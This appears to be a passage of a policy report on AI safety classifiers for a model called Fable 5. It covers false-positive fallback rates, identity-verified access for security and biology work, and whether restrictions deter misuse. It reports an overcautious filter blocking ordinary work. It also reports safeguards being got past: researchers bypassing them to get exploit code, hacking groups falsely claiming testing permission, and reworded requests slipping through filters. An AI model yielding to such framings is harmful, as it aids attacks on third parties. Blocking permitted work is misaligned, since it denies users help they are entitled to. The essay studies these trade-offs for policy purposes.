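The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Given their prompts, the model identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic considered this routine defensive work, partly because weaker models could do the same. It still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

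The 19-day suspension cut off everyone who used the model, including people who wanted help with a spreadsheet. The loss was probably smaller than it sounds, because Opus 4.8 was still available and the Harvard research on the suspension found that developers merged nearly as much code with an older model.

The new classifier caused a longer-lasting problem. Anthropic said the classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, which the company lists as benign uses, but didn't say how much more often. By Anthropic's account, the change prevented little harm, since the technique exposed no ability unique to Fable 5. The strongest reason for the change may have been that it helped get the model back online.

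Some users thought the model had become less intelligent when it returned. A software developer who blogs as paddo says in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (2026) that an outside testing company found the model unchanged. A classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

### Narrower filters in August and September

In August, Anthropic reduced the number of blocked biology questions, and biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in its testing, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The company rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked a range of experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples.

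Before this, the filter had stopped some very simple questions. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after launch triggered a fallback. If the August test reflected ordinary use, about 85% of the biology requests the launch filter caught were ones Anthropic was willing to allow two months later. The remaining 15% included legitimate work, because Anthropic continued to block most professional research in virology, toxicology and drug design.

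Security restrictions eased in September with Fable 5.1. Logan Kelly, writing for the software company Waxell, quotes Anthropic as saying users of Claude Code, its coding agent, could expect around 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards. Kelly also describes this as 60% fewer false positives, but interventions include correct blocks, so false positives may have fallen by a different amount.

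The 60% fall is relative to the previous safeguards on Fable 5, which may mean the stricter classifier from July. If that classifier had doubled the number of interventions, a 60% fall would leave 80% of the number at launch. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but also that the safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

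The release also allowed a rare direct measurement of how much the safeguards reduce performance. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, so a difference between their scores should come from the safeguards. On Terminal-Bench, a test of work done by typing commands to a computer, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 percentage points lower, and paddo says the tasks involved no cybersecurity work. If the difference isn't chance, the safeguards must have affected at least 5.1% of the tasks, since blocking a task can remove at most one success. If a weaker model took over the blocked tasks and its chance of success was only 30 percentage points lower, the safeguards would have affected about 17% of the tasks.

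The remaining restrictions were still considerable in October, when Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* said that Fable 5 and 5.1 could assist with routine cybersecurity tasks but that users should expect "high fallback rates". It did not recommend either model for professional biology research. The page also said that false positives were rarest for biology, attempts to copy the model and frontier AI development, which implies that they were most common for cybersecurity. The November results for Opus 5.5 suggest that Anthropic also strictly restricted security work on models other than Fable.

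### What a session rate hides

A fallback rate of 5% of sessions could mean that everyone gets a fallback in one session out of 20, or that a few people get one constantly. Suppose specialists in security and biology account for 4% of sessions and get a fallback in every one, while other people get one in 1% of their sessions. The overall rate would be just under 5%, but the specialists could hardly use the product for their work.

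Mike Famulare, a scientist who models diseases, said he hit a fallback in essentially every session at launch, according to a report by The Register summarised in The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*. Test results from Vals AI show a similarly uneven effect. Counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's overall score only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but lowered its score on graduate-level science questions from 93.18% to 55.56%.

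Willison, in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, reports Anthropic's estimate that the safeguard against frontier AI development affected 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If all of that traffic came from 0.1% of organisations, and they sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would affect about 30% of their requests. AI developers probably send much more than average, which would lower that share, but it would still be far above 0.03%.

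Heavy users also encounter more fallbacks. If 5% of sessions have a fallback and sessions are independent, someone with 40 sessions a month has about an 87% chance of at least one. Sessions also contain different numbers of requests. If each has 100 requests and a flagged session has only one flagged request, 5% of sessions is the same as 0.05% of requests. A company could truthfully publish either number, but the per-request rate would make fallbacks seem much rarer.

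Filters are especially likely to interrupt long coding tasks. Suppose a filter has a 0.1% chance of stopping each step, independently of the others. A 20-step task then has a 2% chance of being interrupted, and a 1,000-step task has a 63% chance. Anthropic says that Fable 5's advantage over its other models grows with the length and complexity of the task, so a fallback also reduces performance the most on these tasks.

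When a flag makes one of Claude's apps fall back to a weaker model, the conversation stays with that model until the user switches back. The filter may then trigger again, because the original request is still part of the conversation. According to the help page, the checks cover everything the model reads, including files and web pages. A programmer's request can therefore be blocked because of a comment someone else left in the code.

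The session rate can also fall when nothing has improved. If a penetration tester gives up on Fable 5 and moves to another model, she stops adding flagged sessions to the average, so the product looks less restrictive even though she no longer gets any value from it.

### Whether the wide margin was worth it

Anthropic chose the wide margin mainly to release Fable 5 sooner. The company says waiting for more precise biology safeguards would have delayed the model by weeks or months. During that delay, every session would have run on an older model. With the wide margin, more than 95% of sessions ran entirely on Fable 5, and the specialists could still use Opus 4.8, as they had before the release.

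The second reason is that a wide margin makes jailbreaks less dangerous. A trick that gets slightly past the filter will probably reach only requests that were harmless anyway. Anthropic thinks this happened with the jailbreaks reported by the end of June. The third reason is the size of the possible harm. Anthropic believed that Fable 5 could significantly help someone developing a biological weapon, and that such people know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research. If that is right, many mistaken fallbacks could be worth accepting, as in the invented catastrophic case earlier.

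These reasons are strongest in the first weeks after release. In the argument from speed, the alternative to a broad filter is no release at all, but once the model is out, the alternative is a better filter. Biology fallbacks fell by 85% within two months, so the broad filter seems to have been partly a temporary result of launching early, though security professionals have seen less improvement.

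AI Catalog cites a TechCrunch report in which cybersecurity researchers complained that the guardrails were too strict for legitimate work. Goldman reports that even Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". The more serious complaint is that safeguards hinder defenders more than attackers. Campbell and colleagues point out that attackers can choose tools without safeguards, while defenders often have to use what their employer allows.

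The fallback to an older model reduces this burden, but less for security than for other subjects. The older model, Opus 4.8, answers questions about protein well, but it may also refuse a request for a harmless proof of concept, because it has its own filters and refused 93% of such requests in CyberDualEval. Anthropic says it will keep the high-risk category closed until it can better identify trustworthy users, so security professionals may depend more on verified access than on better filters.

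### Figures that developers would have to publish

The most useful missing figure is the false-positive rate per request, given separately for ordinary coding, security work and everything else. Developers already know how many requests they flag, so they could estimate this rate by having reviewers read only a random sample of the flagged requests. If a filter flags 0.5% of coding requests and 90% of the sample is legitimate, the false-positive rate is about 0.45%. With a sample of about 400, the 90% figure would be accurate to within 3 percentage points.

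Anthropic has the data to do this, because it keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days and says that one purpose is to find and reduce false positives. Keeping the traffic reduces users' privacy, and it led the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, to withhold its secret questions from Fable 5. Since users have already given up that privacy, it would be reasonable for Anthropic to publish what it learns from the data.

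The reviewers should work outside the company and separately count the legitimate requests that the filter blocked by mistake and those that the developer meant to block. A better classifier could reduce the first count, but the requests in the second would stay blocked even if the classifier made no mistakes.

Developers should also publish how the blocks are spread among users, for example the share of accounts that are blocked in more than a quarter of their sessions. A breakdown by profession would be even better, but many users never state their profession. Putting a value on the blocks would still require the follow-up research described earlier.

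Developers need to measure each announced improvement against a fixed baseline. Nobody outside Anthropic can combine its figures into a current rate, because the 85% covers biology fallbacks across its products, the 60% covers cybersecurity interventions per session in one product, and the 5% covers sessions of every kind. If a developer reran the same large set of legitimate requests after every filter change, and published the results alongside the share of known harmful requests the filters caught, users could tell whether the filters had become more accurate or had only changed in strictness.

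## Whether checking the user's identity spares legitimate users

Verified access may help a penetration tester whose requests the developer means to block, if she can prove what she does for a living. A more accurate filter can't help her, because it would still block those requests. How much verification helps legitimate users depends on how many can pass the check and how much of their work it then allows.

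### Applying for access

On 6 October 2026, Anthropic replaced its single level of access for security professionals with three tiers. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, an independent researcher with a paid account applies as follows:

1. She signs in to an online portal and chooses to apply as an individual.
2. She shows a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may have to take a live selfie.
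3. She describes her security work and accepts the terms.
4. Anthropic aims to reply within two days. If it turns her down, she can reapply after seven days.

Organisations must also give their business registration details and confirm that they protect their accounts against theft.

OpenAI's equivalent is Trusted Access for Cyber, which it now also calls Daybreak. Individual applicants must be adults with a paid plan, verify their identity and own a hardware security key, a small device that proves who is signing in. OpenAI also turns off password sign-in and ordinary email recovery for their accounts, so someone who loses every key may lose the account.

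| Tier | Who may apply | What it is for | Target wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Responding to incidents, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Two days |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Attack tests on systems such as power grids | None |
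| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Defensive work, with fewer refusals on some models | Not stated |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Penetration testing, writing exploits, use of specialised cyber models | Not stated |

Users need further approval, beyond Daybreak Red, to use GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's newest specialised model. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to find and confirm exploitable flaws while staying within the limits a researcher sets. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reported that OpenAI released it on 5 November, at first to a small number of approved customers.

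Neither company seems to have published how many people have applied, how many it approved or how long they waited. The nearest figure is from April, when OpenAI planned to expand its programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). The wait can be short. Anthropic approved a researcher writing for AppSec Santa (2026) the same day Claude blocked them, but this was under the earlier version of the programme.

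### What approval unlocks

Both companies offer individuals only the lower tier. At OpenAI, Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra currently keep their standard safeguards for users in that tier. A verified individual must therefore choose between OpenAI's strongest general models, with their usual refusals, and a less capable model that refuses less often.

In one test reported in *Access Restricted to Vetted Partners*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% of sensitive cyber requests with its standard safeguards and about 2% through Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.5-Cyber, an older model for more trusted users, answered 57.3%. On these figures, verification gets an individual about five more answers per thousand requests. The test probably understates the value of Daybreak Blue, because only the higher tier is meant to allow many of the sensitive requests. OpenAI said in May that GPT-5.5 with trusted access was its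 strongest broadly useful model for most defensive teams. But the lower tier seems to offer almost nothing to someone who writes exploits legitimately and works alone.

Anthropic's lower tier includes its Mythos models, which only a small group of organisations could use in June. Every tier still bans some activities, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system with traffic until it fails) and mass destruction of data. Anthropic also warns that approved users will still sometimes be blocked by mistake.

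Approval for security work doesn't change the biology safeguards. Anthropic has a separate Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives life science professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards. OpenAI also runs a biology programme. Applicants must prove their identity, their affiliation with an organisation and their authority to apply on its behalf, and their research purpose must fit the organisation's mission. A scientist between jobs would struggle to meet those conditions.

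### What applicants give up

./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) is an angry account by a product engineer who asked Claude Code to look for security problems in his own product. Claude Code found one that needed a one-line fix, and then a safeguard stopped the work. He objected that applying for approval meant handing over a passport, waiting several days and losing any exemption from data retention, with no guarantee of success. He used an open-weight model instead, which confirmed the flaw and helped him fix it.

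Anthropic says people don't need verification for everyday secure development, so this block may have been a mistake. But the engineer still had to apply or go elsewhere.

His complaint about data is partly right. Anthropic requires data retention for everyone in the programme, though organisations that already have an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models can keep that exemption for internal work. Anthropic may keep conversations beyond the usual 30 days if its automated systems flag them. Security work is especially likely to be flagged, so Anthropic may keep more of defenders' data for longer. OpenAI doesn't include zero data retention with Daybreak, but customers who have it can use GPT-6 Cyber with an additional privacy setup.

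Anthropic says a contractor called Persona holds the ID and selfie that users submit. The check doesn't accept digital IDs, temporary paper IDs or photocopies, which shuts out people who have no other document. Nationality can also matter, because OpenAI's identity check for developers accepted government ID only from supported countries.

A two-day wait does little harm if a team applies before it needs access, but it may be far too long for a team already under attack.

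Small firms face more obstacles than large ones. A penetration testing firm can qualify for Anthropic's Red Team Access with one strong credential, such as recent credit for discovering a publicly catalogued flaw. A smaller firm without one must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers and supply a recent report, contract or client reference. It must also run background checks and control its staff's devices. A skilled tester who has just started her own business usually won't qualify. If she does, she needs a second approval before using the access for clients.

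O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, argues that these programmes protect companies that can afford them but leave volunteer open-source maintainers to deal with the flaws that automated tools discover. This somewhat overstates the exclusion, since Anthropic accepts open-source maintainers for Defense Access and OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* invites them to ask for subsidised access. But OpenAI promises neither the subsidy nor access to a model, and individual maintainers still can't apply for the strongest tools.

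Users can also lose access after passing the check. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user describes losing access after more than a month because of a fault the company confirmed. The user reapplied as instructed, but the system ruled them ineligible, and support staff said they could not change the decision. Other users reported similar losses in *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, including one who lost access a day after approval. These posts show that an honest user may have no effective appeal, though they can't show how common the problem is.

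### Judging the request instead of the person

The engineer with the one-line fix might not have needed verification if the filter had classified his request more accurately. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal et al., 2026) proposes doing this by rating what a request would accomplish and ignoring the user's stated purpose.

One of their examples gives an AI agent the password to a company's cloud storage. The agent must find every file with "password", "credential" or "key" in its name, download the files, and then erase the past day's activity logs. Security experts rated the request on five dimensions:

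| Dimension | What it measures | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive Action Contribution | How much of an attack the model would carry out | Meaningful, the third of four levels |
| Offensive Risk | How much harm the attack could do | Medium, the third of five levels |
| Technical Complexity | How much expertise the model would supply | Low to moderate |
| Defensive Benefit | How much the answer could improve security | Limited |
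| Expected Frequency for Legitimate Users | How often honest users ask for this | Low |

A developer then chooses a rule that turns the ratings into a decision. The strictest rule that Linder and colleagues illustrate allows a request only if its risk is low and its defensive benefit is at least moderate. The cloud request's risk is too high, so the model would refuse it. A more permissive rule could also consider that the task needs little expertise, so many attackers could do it without AI.

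Three leading models refused this request when it came with an openly malicious introduction but carried it out when the introduction was different, although the requested actions were identical. An attacker could therefore get help by not mentioning the crime.

The framework would probably favor the engineer's request. Linder and colleagues rate a search for common flaws in private code as only a minimal contribution to an attack, and they consider finding and fixing such flaws quite common among defenders. They raise the rating to meaningful if the user also asks for an exploit.

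But a penetration tester and a criminal may ask for the same exploit. Their requests would get the same ratings, so only information about the person or the target can separate them. An attacker can also split a job into small requests that each look harmless. The framework estimates how often honest users make a request but not how often attackers do, so it lacks the base rate needed to weigh harm against benefit. Linder and colleagues suggest adding an estimate for attackers. They also suggest combining the two approaches, with more permissive rules for people who have passed stricter checks.

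An AI developer could judge the content first and ask for proof of identity only when it is too risky for an anonymous user. Most programmers would then never have to prove their identity.

### Which users a developer can check

A profession check works only if legitimate users have something that most wrongdoers lack. A penetration tester may have certificates, an employer and written permission to attack a system. A virologist has a laboratory and an institution that can confirm her research. A fraudster can't easily invent a testing firm with a year of history, certified staff and real clients, though such credentials don't prove good character and an attacker might steal a verified account.

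Persuasive writing has no such profession. Job applicants, shopkeepers, tenants and parents have good reasons to ask for a convincing letter, so a developer would have to verify nearly everyone. Verification would confirm who they are but not whether they are honest, so a thief with a valid passport would pass. Knowing his name could help police find him and make it harder for him to return after a ban, though scammers often have access to other people's documents.

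Ordinary coding has the same problem. People who use AI to code include students, scientists and hobbyists, and many professional programmers have no licence. Anyone who runs a website needs help with security, including the engineer above, who was not a security specialist.

Some persuasive writers are easier to check, because charities and political campaigns often appear in public registers. A developer could verify organisations that want to send thousands of tailored messages without checking people who want a single letter. This would not stop a thief who asks for one email and sends out copies himself.

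### The cost of checking everyone

The burden of verifying everyone who wants help with persuasive writing can be estimated roughly for the United States, which had about 115 million adult AI users in March 2026. AI is worth an estimated $172 billion a year to those users. All the other inputs below are assumptions.

Suppose the check takes each user 15 minutes, worth $5. The one-off cost is then $575 million. Suppose also that 5% of users can't or won't verify, and lose 10% of the value they get from AI. That costs them $172 billion × 0.05 × 0.10, or $860 million a year. The total for the first year is about $1.4 billion.

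Suppose the check keeps out a fifth of scammers and they give up scamming. If they caused a fifth of the $893 million in AI-related losses reported to the FBI, the check would prevent about $180 million of harm a year, an eighth of its first-year cost.

The result reverses under the most extreme estimate of AI's role, which is that it contributed to all $17.7 billion of reported online fraud. A fifth of that is about $3.5 billion, so the check would be worthwhile even if the excluded scammers still did half their usual harm.

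By comparison, if 500,000 American security workers each spent two hours applying, and their time were valued at $60 an hour, the total cost would be $60 million, about a tenth of the one-off cost of checking everyone. In return, the workers would get access to tools that developers restrict mainly to prevent much greater harm.

Checking ID only when a filter flags a request would not necessarily spare many legitimate users. If the filter wrongly flagged 2% of honest requests at random, someone who made 12 honest writing requests a month would have about a 95% chance of having to show ID within a year. Fewer people would have to show ID if the filter kept wrongly flagging the same people.

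### How much of the benefit survives

An approval rate alone would be a misleading measure of success, because people who expect to fail or refuse to show ID never apply. If the affected users do work of similar value, the share of lost value that verification restores is roughly

share who apply × share approved × share of their blocked work that approval unlocks

Verification would restore only 24% of the work that affected users lost if half of them applied, the developer approved 80% of applicants, and approval unlocked 60% of their blocked work. The developer could still truthfully advertise an 80% approval rate.

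Developers could measure all three shares. They know which accounts their filters block, so they could count how many of those users later apply for approval and survey a sample of the rest. Reviewers would have to remove real attackers from the count. For approved users, developers could compare how often the filters block similar work before and after approval. They should publish the results separately for individuals, small firms and large firms, and by country.

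Developers should also report how often they ban verified accounts for misuse, compared with unverified accounts that do similar work. To measure how much waiting for access slows applicants' work, a developer could give a random half of low-risk applicants temporary access as soon as they apply, then compare how quickly the two groups fix the flaws they find.

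## Whether restrictions reduce everyday misuse

Verified access and better filters reduce the burden of a restriction on honest users. How much harm the restriction prevents depends on what offenders do after a refusal or a ban. Some give up, while others reword the request or switch to another chatbot or an open-weight model. The restriction prevents harm only if they stop or end up with a worse tool.

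### What attackers run

The best evidence on which tools offenders use is about hacking. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has observed more AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers have combined programs meant for authorised security testing with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". They exploit only familiar weaknesses, but the NCSC says AI has made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

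*What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes a market that resells access to American models at a steep discount, using stolen keys and accounts registered in bulk. Buyers can get around a ban or an identity check because they use someone else's account. Their requests still go through the developer's servers, so resold access doesn't by itself get around a safety classifier. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on their own computer avoids all three.

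ARTEX, released in July 2026, is the testing program that currently gets the most attention. It can carry out a whole break-in, from studying the target to stealing data, with little human involvement, according to Vehent (2026) in *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models*. It works with whichever language model the operator chooses. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) reports that Chinese models were the most common on installations that attackers controlled. DeepSeek's Flash models dominated because they were capable and fairly cheap, and showed no obvious guardrails when attackers presented the work as penetration testing. Vehent concludes that account bans no longer work against attackers who run their own models.

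Other evidence suggests that attackers still want the leading models. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026) summarises a WIRED article about four groups active between May and August. All four had left their AI systems open on the web, so the security company CrowdStrike could examine those systems. The groups mostly used versions of Claude, along with some DeepSeek models. They often got past the safeguards by claiming that they had permission to test the target.

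These groups could already use open-weight models as a substitute, but they chose to deceive Claude, so they presumably thought it was better for some of the work. Neither sample is representative, since the FBI's finding covers users of one program and CrowdStrike's covers groups careless enough to leave their servers open.

### Scammers on ordinary chatbots

Many scammers use mainstream products. OpenAI found networks, probably based in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, that used ChatGPT for scam scripts, impersonation, translation and conversations with victims. In August 2026 it banned the accounts of an operation in Poipet, Cambodia, that ran romance, fake-investment and police-impersonation scams, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. OpenAI's latest threat report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October,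 describes Russian and Iranian influence campaigns that used fake journalists and a think tank as fronts.

Some offenders combine several tools. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation, probably Russian, that used ChatGPT to write video prompts apparently intended for other models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that a Cambodian network posing as a dating agency for young men in Indonesia used both hand-typed ChatGPT prompts and an automated chatbot.

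Threat reports, including Anthropic's, can't show what share of scammers use mainstream products, because each developer sees only its own users. A scammer who has always used an open-weight model won't appear in these developers' records.

A scammer who uses ChatGPT doesn't necessarily depend on it, because many other models could do simple tasks such as translation if ChatGPT started refusing them. The hackers' use of Claude is better evidence of dependence, because they chose it despite its safeguards.

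### Whether a weaker model is good enough

An offender loses almost nothing by switching to a substitute that works just as well. During the dispute over Fable 5 in June, Anthropic tested whether less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found. Several could, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had a strong interest in this result because it wanted the government to lift its controls on Fable 5. The test also covered only the vulnerabilities described in one disputed report, so it doesn't show that these models are equally good at hacking in general.

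An independent evaluation quoted by Lawfare compared Kimi 2.5 with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which were one to two months older. Kimi was competitive with them on structured cybersecurity tasks but worse at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

The most capable models are also improving. On 1 December, the NCSC described "a significant step up in cyber capability" after two AI models solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. If open-weight models can't yet solve that test, restricting this level of hacking ability could prevent some attacks for a while.

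Common attacks need much less skill. CrowdStrike is tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). Eric Loui of CrowdStrike said that older open models such as DeepSeek's worked well enough for many attackers. These models' safeguards are easy to overcome, and an attacker who gets a refusal can start a new session and try again. In an attack on an Argentine healthcare organisation, the attacker gave an agent only rudimentary instructions. Within 90 minutes, the agent had found and exploited one of the oldest kinds of website flaw, which let it send its own commands to a database.

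### Who gives up

A refusal can still prevent misuse when substitutes exist, because switching takes effort. Running an open-weight model requires some technical skill and a suitable computer, owned or rented. A teenager who asks a chatbot on a whim how to get into a classmate's account may drop the idea after a refusal.

The effort needed to get around a refusal also depends on how many developers refuse. Suppose one developer blocks 100 would-be scammers, and 90 of them switch to a competitor's chatbot. If every leading developer blocked them, perhaps only 70 would find an open-weight model or a reseller, so the number who give up would rise from 10 to 30. But honest users would lose more too, because they could no longer take a wrongly blocked request to another leading chatbot.

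The people who give up are probably the least committed, and they may do the least harm. If those 30 would have caused 5% of the group's losses, the restriction stops 30% of the offenders but prevents only 5% of the losses. An organised operation like the one in Poipet has much more reason to look for another tool, and more people who can search for one.

Restricting access to a tool may do little once it has spread, as the withdrawal of ARTEX shows. Its public code repository went offline on 8 October, but the program did not become scarce. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June and late November, of which 7,596, or about 90%, first appeared after the takedown. Some of the panels belong to researchers and professional testers, and ARTEX might have spread even faster if the original repository had stayed up.

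### The record of account bans

By October 2025, OpenAI had disrupted and reported more than 40 malicious networks since it began publishing threat reports in February 2024, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. The company therefore finds and removes some offenders, but the count doesn't measure how much harm the bans prevented, because it doesn't include what the offenders did next.

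There is some evidence that banned users carry on. OpenAI counts the probable Russian operation as a repeat offender. IT Brew (2025) quotes Zohaib Ahmed, who runs a company that detects deepfakes, as saying that offenders move between models when a developer bans them. He gives no figures, and his company sells an alternative to safeguards in the model. Bianco (2026), in *The safety penalty*, a post for the security group Cisco Talos, says that banned state-sponsored attackers moved to models they host themselves, but cites no evidence.

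The benefit of a ban depends mostly on how long it interrupts the work. If a scam operation needs two days to set up new accounts after a ban, it loses about 7% of a month's work. In Poipet, OpenAI also blocked new registrations, which may have kept the operation off ChatGPT for longer. But the scams would resume as soon as the scammers had another model running.

One advantage of bans over refusals is that investigators can learn how an operation works before closing its account. OpenAI says it shares what it learns with partners where appropriate. A bank or messaging service could use that information to stop the operation even if the operation switches models. If a strict filter drives scammers to open-weight models, developers lose this source of information.

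### Security firms that switch to avoid refusals

Legitimate users are moving to open-weight models too. TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026) reports that Hugging Face staff had 17,600 intrusion logs to analyse after the attack on the company. Claude Opus and Fable largely refused to examine the attack commands and other evidence, so the staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model.

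Security vendors now design their products so that work can continue when a model refuses a request. In July, 15 of them formed the Agentic SOC Alliance, which has proposed a system that lets security teams replace one model with another. Using several models can also help teams find more vulnerabilities. Palo Alto Networks found that no single model detected more than 40% of the vulnerabilities in its tests, and that the leading models' findings overlapped surprisingly little.

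Rewording a request can also get it past a filter. The security company ExtraHop asked AI agents to investigate an attack on a known Windows flaw, and many refused when the request named the flaw. Most completed the investigation when the team described a server making connections it shouldn't make. One major model refused every version. Attackers can reword their requests too, so this workaround reduces both the burden on defenders and the harm the filter prevents.

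Bianco says that changing models delayed even Hugging Face's response. He recommends that security teams track how often their models refuse and have another model ready.

### How substitution changes the break-even point

In the break-even condition, b is the share of harm that a block removes and a is the share of value that a blocked honest user loses. The favourable everyday case assumed that both were 1, which gave a product of 2. If 70% of blocked offenders switch to an alternative at no loss and the rest give up, b falls to 0.3 and the product falls to 0.6. The restriction then does more harm than it prevents, and the developer would have to cut its false-positive rate from 0.2% to 0.12% to break even.

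If some offenders switch to a worse tool, the calculation becomes

b = 1 − s × k

where s is the share who switch and k is the share of their former harm that they still do. The table applies this to the favourable case, assuming that all offenders would have done equal harm:

| Share who switch | Harm they still do | Harm removed (b) | Product if honest users lose everything | Product if honest users lose half |
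|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100% | 70% | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| 70% | 80% | 44% | 0.88 | 1.76 |
| 70% | 100% | 30% | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 90% | 100% | 10% | 0.2 | 0.4 |

In this case, the restriction is worthwhile if b is more than half of a. So it matters whether offenders or honest users can more easily get help elsewhere. Both can easily use another chatbot to write an email, or write it themselves. For security work, attackers may find other help more easily than defenders, because defenders often have less choice of tools.

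Substitution doesn't rule out every restriction. The figures above use the lower estimate of the Value Ratio, 0.005. At the extreme estimate of 0.1, the same filter would still have a product of 2 even if blocking removed only 5% of the harm and honest users lost all the benefit.

### A study of what offenders do next

The simplest study would compare scam or attack rates before and after a provider tightened its rules, but the effect could be too small to detect. Suppose the provider's models contribute to 5% of all scams, and the new filter catches 80% of those scams and removes 30% of the harm from each one it catches. Total harm from scams would then fall by 1.2%. UK losses to authorised payment scams rose by 22% in the year to early 2026, and a 1.2% fall would not be noticeable against a rise that large.

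A better study would follow the offenders the provider blocks. OpenAI's investigators already link some accounts to activity elsewhere online. When they have more suspected scam networks than they can handle at once, they could choose at random which to ban first. Researchers could then count each network's new websites, messages and reported victims, and compare the banned networks with those still waiting. Banning networks in random order wouldn't leave more scammers active than any other order. Investigators should still act immediately on the most harmful networks and leave them out of the study.

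By the rule of thumb used earlier, the study would need about 180 networks in each group to detect a 30% fall in harm, if the standard deviation were as large as the average. Harm probably varies more than that between scam networks, so even 360 networks in total might be too few. OpenAI publicly reported just over 40 malicious networks of all kinds in about 20 months. Several developers would therefore have to pool their cases, or include smaller operations that don't usually appear in public reports.

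For hacking, some of the data already exists. Vehent notes that CrowdStrike recovered session histories from ARTEX operators' servers. If these include refusals, researchers could count how often the attacker reworded the request, started a new session, changed models or stopped. They could also estimate k by checking whether attacks took longer or failed more often after a change of model.

Session histories wouldn't include people who gave up after one refusal from an ordinary chatbot and never installed anything. To estimate their number, a developer could survey a random sample of users who had one flagged request and ask what they did next. Few offenders would answer honestly, so the developer would learn more about users who meant no harm than about the people it meant to stop.
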